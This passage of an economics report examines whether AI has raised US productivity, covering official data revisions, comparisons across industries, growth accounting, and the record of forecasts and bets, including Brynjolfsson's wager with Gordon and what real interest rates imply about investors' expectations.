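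The correction came mostly from GDP growth, which statisticians raised from 3.4% to 4.3%. Because the nonfarm business sector is three quarters of GDP, a 0.9-point increase in GDP growth that comes entirely from that sector raises the sector's output growth by about 1.2 points. The revision lowered productivity growth in manufacturing, which the BLS measures with different data. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported manufacturing productivity growth of 0.3%, and the outlet's December report, *US Productivity Jumps 4.9% in Third Quarter 2026* (2026), reported a fall of 0.5%.

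Revisions of this size are common. The table shows annual rates for the nonfarm business sector.

| Quarter | First estimate | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% | 1.6% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.8% | 0.3%, then 0.8% again |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.6% | 4.9% |

Quartz (2026) reported in June that the revised productivity figure for the first quarter of 2026, 0.3%, was below the 0.5% economists had expected. Two months later, the BLS returned to its original estimate.

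Even without revisions, quarterly productivity growth swings widely. It was very strong in the third quarter of 2025, then averaged 1.5% over the next three quarters. GDP growth has been just as uneven, ranging from 0.2% at the end of 2025 to 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026 (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*).

Growth over a full year is steadier, but it also gets revised. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* first put growth over the year to the third quarter of 2026 at 2.1%, and the December revision raised it to 2.4%. The Productivity Institute, a British research organisation, gave growth over the year to the third quarter of 2025 as 1.9%, following the first official estimate. By August 2026 the official figure for that period was 2.5%.

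Part of that increase came from counting fewer hours. Once a year the BLS checks its monthly survey of employers against a fuller count of jobs. In the March issue of *Productivity and Costs*, it lowered its estimates of hours worked for each of six consecutive quarters, beginning in spring 2024, and left output unchanged. This raised its estimate of productivity growth for 2024 from 2.8% to 3.0%. Because of revisions like this, judging whether the trend has changed by half a percentage point takes at least two or three years of data.

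### Did the acceleration start too early?

In February 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, the Stanford economist who helped develop the productivity J-curve, argued in the *Financial Times* that the gains from AI had begun. He wrote that new data for 2025 suggested the US was "transitioning out of this investment phase into a harvest phase". Andrew McAfee, his frequent co-author, quotes the article in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*. The two co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI, so they have a commercial interest in the answer.

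If Brynjolfsson is right, measured productivity growth should stay high for years as firms benefit from the training and redesign they have already paid for. The 2025 figures fit this prediction, but anything that made output grow faster than hours worked would have produced the same figures. Productivity growth was also lower in 2025 than in 2024, even though firms were using AI more.

Carollo and colleagues, at the Federal Reserve, conclude that the pickup in productivity growth mostly came from causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They finished most of their analysis in June 2026, before the strong third quarter, but later data can't change when the acceleration began. Syverson also argues from timing, since he dates the start of faster growth to mid-2022, when AI investment was still very small compared with the economy. He points instead to the burst of new businesses and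 job changes as the pandemic eased, which may have moved workers to firms where they produced more.

This is good evidence that generative AI did not start the acceleration, but weaker evidence about what has kept growth high since. The effects of the post-pandemic reshuffling may have faded by 2025, and AI may have replaced them as the cause of faster growth. Syverson allows for this possibility and thinks AI becomes a more plausible cause the longer growth stays high. Carollo and colleagues also expect AI to have large and lasting effects eventually.

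Much of the disagreement disappears if "AI" includes older kinds. Daniel Rock, who also worked on the J-curve research, told McAfee that the machine learning of the 2010s, such as systems that forecast demand or recognise images, probably shows up in today's statistics. He thinks generative AI is too new to do so. That would make Brynjolfsson right about AI in general and Carollo and colleagues right about generative AI.

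### Do the industries that use AI most grow fastest?

Comparing industries avoids some of the problems with timing. A business cycle affects most industries at once, so if productivity growth speeds up more in industries that use AI heavily than in the rest, AI becomes a more likely explanation.

Syverson calculated each sector's contribution to national productivity growth by multiplying the sector's productivity growth by its share of hours worked. He then compared how much this contribution changed between 2007–2019 and 2019–2025 with the share of firms in the sector that used AI in 2025. Sectors with more AI use saw larger increases, but the relationship was weak enough to be due to chance. Retail weakened it considerably, because the sector's productivity accelerated strongly although few retailers use AI. Without retail, the relationship is more than twice as strong and much less likely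 to be due to chance. Syverson warns against simply dropping the sector, and rightly, since retail accounts for a large part of the pickup that needs explaining.

Çakır Melek and Miller ran two tests with more detailed data. In the first, industries with higher AI adoption had faster productivity growth between late 2023 and mid-2025. When the share of firms using AI was 10 percentage points higher, annual growth was about 2 points higher. AI use can hardly account for all of that difference. If the additional users were firms of average size and produced all of it, each would have had to raise its productivity by about 20% a year. The more likely explanation is that industries such as software were growing quickly long before generative AI and were also the first to adopt it.

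The second test deals with this better because it looks at how much each industry's contribution to national growth had risen since the 2010s. AI adoption explained less than 3% of the differences between industries. Manufacturing's contribution rose more than the information sector's, although manufacturing used AI less. An industry's contribution depends on its size as well as its growth, so a large gain in a small industry would add little to national growth. But the test does show that the industries using AI most did not, as a group, drive the national acceleration.

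A few industries accounted for the whole net increase in productivity from late 2022 to mid-2025. Çakır Melek and Miller ranked industries by their contribution and added them up from the bottom. The lower-ranked industries, which produced 64% of the economy's output, contributed nothing on balance because gains in some cancelled losses in others. The net increase came from the industries that produced the other 36%. The four largest contributors were retail, information, professional and technical services, and real estate. They had also led in the 2010s, but their contributions nearly doubled on average. Çakır Melek and Miller suggest that this could be an early stage, with gains spreading later as more industries adopt AI. It could also mean that a few industries did well for reasons unrelated to AI.

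### The information sector

Productivity is growing fastest in a sector where AI should matter early. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) covers publishing (which includes software), broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing. Output per worker in this sector rose by 13.7% between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, compared with 2.2% in the whole economy.

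The gap looks less dramatic compared with the sector's past growth. Since 2010, the sector's output per worker has grown by an average of 7.7% a year, compared with 1.2% for the whole economy, so both were growing about 1.8 times as fast as usual. The sector's growth rate still rose much more in percentage points, by 6 points compared with about 1 for the economy.

If those 6 points came from AI, they would matter nationally even though the sector employs only 1.8% of workers. If the sector produces 5% of GDP, for example, its acceleration would add about 0.3 points to national growth, roughly a third of the increase in the St. Louis Fed's figures.

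But the information sector also includes data centres, whose expansion raises output per worker even if programmers and journalists work as before. Longer hours would also raise output per worker, and so would laying off the least productive staff, even without AI. To distinguish these effects, researchers would need separate figures on output and hours for software publishers and data centres. Çakır Melek and Miller's breakdown offers some of this detail, showing that the sector's gains have shifted from broadcasting and telecommunications towards both publishing and data processing.

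### Crediting software

Bontadini and colleagues, in a paper hosted by Imperial College London, argue that AI is already visible in the official figures. They use growth accounting, much as Crafts did for steam, and add together two effects. The production effect is TFP growth in making software, multiplied by software's share of the economy. The use effect is growth in the amount of software available to businesses, multiplied by software's share of income.

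Together, the two effects account for half of the growth between 2017 and 2024 and half of the 1.2-point acceleration, or about 0.6 points a year. Bontadini and colleagues argue that software can have such a large effect so soon because producing and delivering it already makes up about 4% of GDP in some economies. Steam engine production took about a century to reach that share in Britain.

If the calculation is right, software was the largest single source of the acceleration identified so far, but it is unclear how much of that contribution came from AI. The method attributes the contribution of all software, including payroll systems and video games, to AI because developers increasingly build software with machine learning. Yet most of the period came before ChatGPT, and cloud computing and the move to remote work could equally have increased investment in software. Growth accounting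 can measure how much software contributed to growth, but not why firms bought more of it.

### Weak hiring

Productivity growth is roughly the growth of output minus the growth of hours, so a firm that meets rising demand without hiring becomes more productive by definition. The US economy has fit this pattern quite well since 2024. Over the year to mid-2026, output in the nonfarm business sector rose by 2.5% and hours by 0.2%. Employers added an average of 63,000 jobs a month in the third quarter, according to Reuters, and cut jobs in November.

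In January 2026, economists at the bank Morgan Stanley thought that much of the 2025 productivity surge was cyclical (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The 4.9% mystery*). In their view, spending by richer households was keeping output high while firms avoided hiring. Existing staff can work harder for a time, but eventually firms have to hire, and productivity growth then falls back. If this explanation is right, productivity growth should be weak when employment next grows strongly.

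That may well explain individual quarters. It is less convincing for the whole period, because hours have hardly grown since the start of 2024, and two and a half years is a long time to keep getting more work out of the same staff. Slow hiring also makes a firm's workforce more experienced, because it takes on fewer beginners. This raises output per hour a little for as long as hiring stays slow.

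AI could be causing firms to hire less, in which case weak hiring would be a sign of AI's effect rather than a rival explanation. There is little evidence that this is happening on a large scale. Lichtenberg cites Oxford Economics research which found that firms were not replacing many workers with AI and were mostly correcting earlier overhiring. More than 90% of the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed had seen no effect of AI on employment.

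### More equipment or better methods?

The data-centre boom could also raise output per hour without making other work more efficient. Investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the first estimate, reported in Rainey (2026), *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*. In Sytsma's breakdown, capital deepening adds 0.6 percentage points a year more than it did in the 2010s, which would be enough to explain the whole pickup. If that is right, AI is raising labour productivity more through the construction of data centres than through the work people do with it.

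TFP should help to decide this, because it rises with better methods but not with additional equipment. Economists disagree, however, about how TFP has changed. Bontadini and colleagues find that its growth rose from 0.4% a year in 2012–2017 to 0.9% in 2017–2024, and Syverson notes the same acceleration in TFP as in labour productivity. But Ilian Mihov, an economist at INSEAD, calculated that the growth of 2024 and 2025 did not come from TFP, and that TFP was falling in 2026, as reported in the Chinese business news service Yicai's article *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* (冯, 2026).

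These results cover different years, so TFP could have grown well until 2023 and poorly afterwards, which would fit the investment boom. But TFP is calculated as a remainder, so it includes any errors in the other estimates. The claim about 2026 has especially weak support. When Mihov gave the interview in July, the only official productivity figure for the year was 0.3% for the first quarter. The BLS soon raised that figure to 0.8%, and much stronger growth followed.

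### The same tools in Europe

Productivity growth has not risen in Europe as it has in the US, even though European firms can buy the same chatbots and coding agents. This suggests that access to these tools is not enough to raise it. Bontadini and colleagues find that Europe was already behind between 2010 and 2019, when its software industry was smaller, its TFP grew more slowly, and its firms added software and other capital more slowly. They expect AI to raise annual productivity growth by up to 1 percentage point in the US in the long run, but by only about 0.3 points in Europe.

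The gap existed before generative AI, so it isn't evidence for or against the technology. It suggests that American growth depends on things other than AI tools, such as how much firms invest and how large the technology industry is. In Britain, firms on the Bank of England's panel estimated that AI had added only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year since early 2024. If AI had added as much in the US, it would account for a sixth to a third of the 0.6-point pickup.

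### How large AI's share could be

The Harvard economist Jason Furman gives a lower figure, telling Yicai that AI may have added about 0.5 percentage points to US productivity in total since 2019. That is roughly an eighth of the extra output per hour that the US has gained because productivity grew at 2.1% a year instead of 1.5%. Furman says the total is small because most firms don't use AI seriously yet, and some have become less productive because their staff spend time working out how to use it. Perhaps 10% have learned to use it well and gained a lot. He is still fairly optimistic, and expects productivity to grow about 2.5% a year, up from 1.5%.

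Baslandze and colleagues surveyed US financial executives, whose answers implied a larger gain from AI, of about 0.6% in revenue per worker in 2025. Productivity grew by 2.1% that year, 0.6 percentage points above the old rate, so AI could in principle explain the whole excess. But the survey may overstate AI's effect, and the excess was larger in 2024, at 1.5 points, when fewer firms used AI.

These estimates put the contribution from using AI at between 0.1 and 0.6 percentage points in 2025. The lower half of that range seems more likely, given how few firms reported any effect. A contribution of 0.2 points would be worth having, but it is smaller than many of the revisions to the annual figures, so nobody could expect to see it clearly in national data.

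### What GDP leaves out

People may also benefit from AI in ways the productivity figures don't measure. The headline figure excludes government and nonprofit organisations, so it would not include the gains from an AI tool that helps a public school teacher prepare better lessons or a charity answer more calls.

Quality is hard to measure even in the business sector. Suppose a software company adds an AI assistant to its product and raises the price by 10%. If statisticians judge the assistant to be worth the extra money, they record 10% more output and no inflation. If they ignore it, they record 10% inflation and no extra output. Carollo and colleagues note that US software prices have risen recently, perhaps partly because of new AI features, so some of the recorded inflation may be output growth.

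Free services can reduce GDP. Someone who used to pay an accountant $300 to prepare a tax return may now prepare it with a free chatbot. GDP falls by $300, although the person has the same tax return and $300 more to spend. If a chatbot cuts the time people spend on their own paperwork from five hours to one, measured output and hours worked don't change, because the statistics don't count unpaid work at home.

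Economists can estimate such benefits by offering people money to give up a service for a month. They vary the amount and carry out some of the offers, so participants have a reason to answer honestly. The smallest payment a person accepts shows roughly what the service is worth to them, and subtracting what they pay for it gives the consumer surplus. For AI, they would have to ask people to give up all chatbots, because losing one matters little if another is free.

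A simple calculation shows how large the missing benefit could be. Suppose 100 million Americans would each want $30, beyond anything they pay now, to go without chatbots for a month. The benefit would be $36 billion a year, or about 0.1% of US GDP. At $100 a month, it would be $120 billion, or about 0.4%. Spread over the four years since ChatGPT appeared, even the larger amount would add only about 0.1 percentage points a year to growth. The benefit could matter a good deal to users and still be too small to noticeably change national productivity growth.

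Average output per hour does not measure who receives the gains. In the second quarter of 2026, workers' pay and benefits made up 52.9% of the nonfarm business sector's output, the lowest share since the BLS series began in 1947. Faster productivity growth has so far not brought the average American worker higher real pay. Over the preceding year, output per hour rose by 2.2%, while hourly pay adjusted for inflation fell by 0.1%. Rising prices account for much of the difference, and nothing in these figures ties it to AI.

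## How the forecasts have fared

Most forecasts of AI's effect on productivity cannot be checked yet, and many are too vague ever to be checked. A few are precise, including a ten-year bet between two economists that is already two-thirds over.

### What makes a forecast testable

A forecast is testable if people who disagree about it now would have to agree, once the data are available, on whether it came true. To be testable, it has to name a quantity and a date. A forecast about AI's effects also needs a baseline, an estimate of what would have happened without AI. Forecasters who aren't certain should give a probability, because "AI could double productivity growth" is compatible with any outcome.

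In Metaculus' *will the annual rate of US labor productivity growth* (2020), a question on a public forecasting site, 38 people together gave a 42% chance that productivity would grow by 2% or more in 2025. The official figure is now 2.1%. One outcome can't prove a probability right or wrong, but the forecast can be scored. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. This forecast scores (1 − 0.42)², or 0.34. Lower scores are better, and this one is slightly worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by always answering 50%. It takes many such scores to tell whether a forecaster is skilled or lucky.

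The baseline is the hardest condition to meet. According to American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*, the Congressional Budget Office assumes that US labour productivity will grow by 1.4% a year, while the White House assumes 2.9%. If it grows by 2.9%, AI could have added the full 1.5 points that Goldman Sachs forecast when measured against the CBO's baseline, but nothing when measured against the White House's, unless the White House had already included gains from AI in its figure.

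Forecasters can avoid this problem by predicting growth so fast that hardly anything but AI could explain it. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out one such bet. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if US real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above its highest level as of a year earlier. Otherwise, the economist Benjamin Moll and one other bettor win. Because output is compared with its earlier peak, a rebound from a recession doesn't count. The population includes only humans, even if statisticians one day include AI systems. The US economy last grew that fast during the Second World War.

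MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against $240,000. It would break even with a 20% chance of winning, because a 20% chance of gaining $240,000 balances an 80% chance of losing $60,000. So the bet shows that MacAskill's side thinks its chance of winning is at least 20%, while the other side thinks it is at most 20%.

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) instead asked people to forecast growth under several assumptions about how fast AI improves, so each forecast has its own comparison. The table sorts these forecasts and the main ones from earlier sections.

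| Forecast | What it predicts | Falls due | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hatzius and colleagues | AI's addition to productivity growth | ten years after adoption becomes widespread | none |
| Acemoglu | AI's addition to TFP | about 2034 | none |
| Arnon | AI's addition to TFP growth, year by year | 2025 onwards | none |
| Sholto Douglas of Anthropic | "economic doublings" | the 2030s | none |
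| Brynjolfsson against Gordon | total productivity growth | early 2030 | equal stakes |
| MacAskill against Moll | a 15% jump in GDP per person | early 2034 at the latest | 20% at break-even |
| Karger and colleagues | GDP growth, overall and by pace of AI progress | 2030 and 2050 | ranges for some forecasts |

The first three concern AI's own contribution, which nobody can observe directly. Official data can settle the two bets, but the one between Brynjolfsson and Gordon includes no estimate of what would have happened without AI. Others have proposed or made broader bets. Kling's *AI and the Economy* discusses the writer Freddie deBoer's offer to bet that the economy will remain basically "normal" through February 2029, judged by unemployment, GDP, wages and inequality. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a bet on dramatic change, for better or worse, that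 runs until the end of 2044.

### The wager between Brynjolfsson and Gordon

Erik Brynjolfsson bet Robert Gordon that US private nonfarm business productivity would grow by an average of more than 1.8% a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. The loser gives $400 to charity, according to irvingwb (2021), a technology blog. Brynjolfsson told Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) that it was "more of a reputational bet".

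Set output per hour at 100 in the last quarter of 2019, just before the wager starts. Ten years of growth at 1.8% would bring it to 119.5 (100 × 1.018¹⁰). The Bureau of Labor Statistics put average growth at 2.1% a year up to the second quarter of 2026, which brings the index to about 114.5 after six and a half years. The third quarter's annual rate of 4.9%, which Reuters reported in December, adds another 1.2%, for a total of about 115.8. The average so far is therefore about 2.2% a year. (The quarterly series also includes government-owned enterprises, which the wager's wording leaves out, but they are too small to matter much here.)

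Output per hour has to rise by another 3.2% in three and a quarter years, or about 1% a year, to reach 119.5. If growth fell back to the 1.5% of 2007–2019, the ten-year average would be just under 2% and Brynjolfsson would win comfortably. Gordon's best chance is another year like 2022, when productivity fell by 1.5%. Productivity would then have to grow by about 2.1% a year over the remaining two and a quarter years for Brynjolfsson to win.

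Data revisions could also affect the outcome. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its average for the period since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% after correcting its count of hours worked. A downward revision of the same size would raise the growth Brynjolfsson still needs by about 0.4 points a year. Fourteen forecasters on the Metaculus question *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year* put his chance of winning at 66%. That seems low given the growth he still needs, but such a small group may not have updated its forecast for the latest data.

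A win for Brynjolfsson would not show that AI caused the acceleration, because he would still win if the other causes he predicted produced all of it. In a 2021 article with Georgios Petropoulos, which irvingwb summarises, he gave three reasons to expect a boom. The first was new technology, especially AI. The second was that the pandemic had forced businesses to adopt remote work, online shopping and telemedicine sooner than they otherwise would have. The third was that government spending and low interest rates would lower unemployment and raise wages, giving firms more reason to save labour.

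The official breakdown of recent productivity growth doesn't clearly point to AI either. Of the growth in 2024, the Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes 1.5 percentage points to TFP, 1.1 to more capital per hour and 0.3 to a more skilled workforce. In 2025, TFP contributed only 0.8 points, capital 0.9 and skills 0.4. If the use of AI at work were the main cause, TFP's contribution should have risen as more firms adopted AI, but it fell by almost half. Annual TFP figures are too erratic for one year to prove much, but the drop doesn't support the idea that AI was behind the strong growth of 2024.

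How demanding the 1.8% threshold is depends on the estimate of growth in the 2010s. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* reports Gordon's point that productivity grew by only 1.1% a year in that decade, so reaching 1.8% would require an increase of more than 60%. Syverson (2026) now puts growth in the 2010s at about 1.5%, which would make the required increase only about 20%. Different start dates and later revisions probably both explain part of the difference. Gordon may lose partly because productivity growth in the 2010s was higher than it first appeared.

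A loss for Brynjolfsson also wouldn't show that AI had failed to raise productivity growth. If productivity would have grown by 1.1% a year without AI and AI added 0.5 percentage points, growth would average 1.6%, and Gordon would win the bet even though AI had raised the growth rate by nearly half.

### What economists and AI experts expect

Karger and colleagues ran their survey from October 2025 to February 2026. They compared the answers of 69 economists, 38 "superforecasters" (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments), 401 members of the public and 52 "AI experts", who were either employees of AI companies or AI policy researchers. Most results treat the AI experts as one group. The questions took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the experts invited completed them, so the views of those who did may be unusual.

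Respondents first judged what AI would be able to do by the end of 2030, choosing between three scenarios:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory.

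On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% probability, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. They then forecast growth in each scenario and made an overall forecast that included all their uncertainty about AI. The table gives the median forecasts of average annual GDP growth for the five years before 2030 and the five years before 2050.

| Group | 2030, overall | 2030, if AI progress is rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, if AI progress is rapid |
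|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Economists' overall forecast of 2.5% growth in 2030 is about half a point higher than most forecasts by government agencies and private forecasters, which range from 1.9% to 2.1%, except for the White House budget office's 2.8%. Much of that half point probably reflects AI, because the economists forecast growth of only 2.0% if AI progress is slow. They expect labour productivity to grow by 2.0% a year by 2030 in the slow scenario and by 3.2% in the rapid one. The difference of 1.2 points is not far below the Goldman Sachs forecast, but it depends on the rapid scenario, which the economists give a one-in-seven chance.

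No group's median forecast is close to 10% annual growth, even assuming machines outperform people at most tasks by 2030. The most common reason economists gave was that earlier technologies had taken decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run the survey, adds that respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh all these obstacles.

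The groups differed little on what AI will be able to do. Economists gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined probability of 61%, AI experts 62%, the public 59% and superforecasters 55%. They disagreed most about growth in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, with the AI experts' median forecast 1.8 percentage points above the economists'. But forecasts varied more within each group than between groups.

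Karger and colleagues pooled economists' forecasts of growth by 2030 and split the total variance, a measure of spread, into four parts to find out what the economists disagreed about.

| Source of the spread | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth in a given scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth in a given scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 4.9% |
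| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will occur | 0.3% |

By this calculation, nearly all of the disagreement is about AI's economic effect rather than its abilities. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite in 2025.

The 0.3% is probably too low. Economists gave full ranges only for the rapid scenario and for their overall forecast, so Karger and colleagues had to treat the slow and moderate scenarios as one. Economists disagreed a lot about how likely the slow scenario was, with the middle half of estimates running from 17 to 60%, but the calculation could not count this as disagreement about AI's abilities. Correcting that would not reverse the conclusion. Moving 43 points of probability from the slow scenario to the moderate one changes expected growth by only about 0.26 points (0.43 × the 0.6-point difference between the two scenarios' growth forecasts),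 while the middle half of economists' overall growth forecasts ran from 2 to 3%.

A more serious problem is that respondents may have imagined different scenarios. One person may read "rapid" as AI just past the stated threshold and another as something far beyond it, so differences in their growth forecasts would partly reflect different assumptions about AI. The survey also displayed historical growth rates prominently, which may have pulled forecasts towards those rates. Cunningham may still be right about people in the industry who expect far more than the rapid scenario describes, because the sample seems to have included few of them.

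The scenarios are also becoming outdated quickly. The Remote Labor Index covers many projects besides software, but Claude Fable 5.2's score of 41% suggests that on computer work, AI has nearly reached the slow scenario for 2030 four years early. In February 2026, a separate panel of experts gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than Karger's respondents had, but made almost the same economic forecasts. That supports the finding that people's beliefs about AI's abilities have little effect on their growth forecasts, or it may mean that economists are slow to update.

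### Economists' record on productivity

Economists missed the last two large changes in US productivity growth before the pandemic, so they have good reason to be modest about these forecasts. In *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (2007), Edge, Laubach and Williams show that forecasters revised their long-run expectations only gradually after growth changed in the 1970s and again in the 1990s, because they could not tell a new trend from a few good or bad years.

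By 2004 economists had accepted that computers were raising productivity growth, just as the boom was ending. Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh, leading experts on growth accounting, projected that productivity would grow 2.6% a year over the next decade. Instead, growth fell to about half its earlier rate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that if productivity had grown as fast from 2005 to 2019 as in the preceding decade, US GDP would have been about $4.2 trillion, or roughly a fifth, higher at the end of 2019.

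Many forecasts go wrong in this way because they assume that recent trends will continue. The table shows how accurate that assumption would have been for US labour productivity, using growth rates from irvingwb, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

| Period | Growth per year | Forecast from the previous period | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1973 | 2.8% | – | – |
| 1973–1995 | 1.5% | 2.8% | 1.3 points too high |
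| 1995–2005 | 2.8% | 1.5% | 1.3 points too low |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% | 2.8% | 1.3 points too high |
| 2019 to mid-2026 | 2.1% | 1.5% | 0.6 points too low |

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019) argue that productivity growth in one decade is almost useless for predicting growth in the next. They were responding to pessimists who expected the weak growth of the 2010s to continue, but the argument applies equally to anyone who extrapolates from the stronger 2020s.

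The typical forecast error in the table is nearly as large as the effect Goldman Sachs expects from AI, and many times larger than the effect Acemoglu expects. So comparing productivity in 2034 with a forecast made in 2024 won't confirm Acemoglu's estimate, even if it is exactly right. Evidence on a gain that small has to come from comparing firms or workers.

Optimists have misread short-term data as well. In 2021, Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos predicted a productivity surge that would match or surpass the boom of the 1990s, citing annualized growth of 5.4% in the first quarter. Productivity fell the next year, and average growth since 2019 is still well below the 1990s boom's 2.8%. Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs was more careful, telling Marketplace in March 2025 that AI's effect on the whole economy still looked "quite negligible" and would take a couple of years to show up in the federal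 data. His forecast can be checked against that data in 2027.

### The radiologists who kept their jobs

Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or possibly ten. His forecast had a date and, for reading scans, a nearly measurable outcome. The Swedish breast-screening trial showed that he was partly right about the technology.

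The mistake was to treat one task as the whole occupation. In a study published in 2013, Dhanoa and colleagues timed radiologists at hospitals in Vancouver and found that they spent only about 36% of their working time interpreting images. They spent the rest on work such as consulting with doctors, performing procedures and teaching. If AI had taken over all of the reading, each radiologist could have handled about 56% more patients (1 ÷ 0.64), and a hospital with a fixed number of patients would have needed about a third fewer radiologists. That would be a large gain in productivity, but no reason to stop training people altogether. The number of patients also isn't fixed, since doctors order more scans when scans are quick and cheap.

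As with software engineers, continued demand for radiologists doesn't show that AI has done little for their productivity.

### What interest rates imply

Investors have money at stake, so market prices may reveal expectations that surveys miss. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* that if people expected AI to bring very fast growth, real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation) would be much higher.

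The reason is that people who expect to be far richer in ten years have little need to save now, and some would like to borrow against their future income. With fewer lenders and more borrowers, rates rise. In the standard model,

real interest rate = impatience + γ × expected growth of consumption per person

Impatience is how much people prefer a pleasure now to the same pleasure next year, and γ measures how strongly they prefer steady consumption to consumption that varies over time. With impatience of 1% a year and a γ of 1, expected growth of 1.5% gives a real rate of 2.5%, and expected growth of 10% gives 11%. With a γ of 2, expected growth of 10% would give 21%. Expecting AI to cause human extinction would raise rates too, because people who don't expect to be alive later have less reason to save.

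Chow and colleagues found that long-term real interest rates tend to be higher when expected growth is higher, which supports the model. Their data came from inflation-linked bonds and surveys of expected growth. When they first made the argument, in early 2023, long-term US real rates were below 2%, so they concluded that investors expected neither explosive growth nor extinction in the next few decades.

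In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi used US bond yields to test whether major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024 changed investors' growth expectations. On average, long-term yields on ordinary government, inflation-linked and corporate bonds fell around the releases and stayed lower for weeks. Yields should have risen if each release had convinced investors that rapid growth was closer. In the standard model, the fall means that investors either lowered their growth forecasts or came to think extreme outcomes, good or bad, were less likely.

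The result has other possible explanations. Yields respond to what investors learn, so they could fall after an impressive release if investors had expected an even better one. The sample of releases is small, and over several weeks yields also react to inflation reports and central bank decisions. The model also treats the whole population as one person. If AI made shareholders rich while millions of workers feared for their jobs, those workers might save more, which would push rates down even as output grew rapidly.

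Rates can also rise for reasons unrelated to growth. Reuters reported in December 2026 that the Federal Reserve was likely to raise its main short-term rate by a quarter of a point, to between 4.00 and 4.25%. Heavy government borrowing raises long-term rates, and so does the data-centre boom, because companies compete for the same savings whether or not their investments pay off. A rise in real rates to 4% would be weak evidence that investors expect an AI boom. Rates that stay low are stronger evidence that investors don't expect growth of 10% or more, because the model predicts that such expectations would raise rates by more than most other forces could offset.

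The test is of little use for detecting smaller gains. With a γ of 1, an extra 1.5 percentage points of growth a year would raise real rates by 1.5 points, which is no more than they have moved in recent years for other reasons. The growth Acemoglu forecasts would raise them by about a tenth of a point. Investors are also predicting the same thing as economists, and they have no better record of past booms to learn from.
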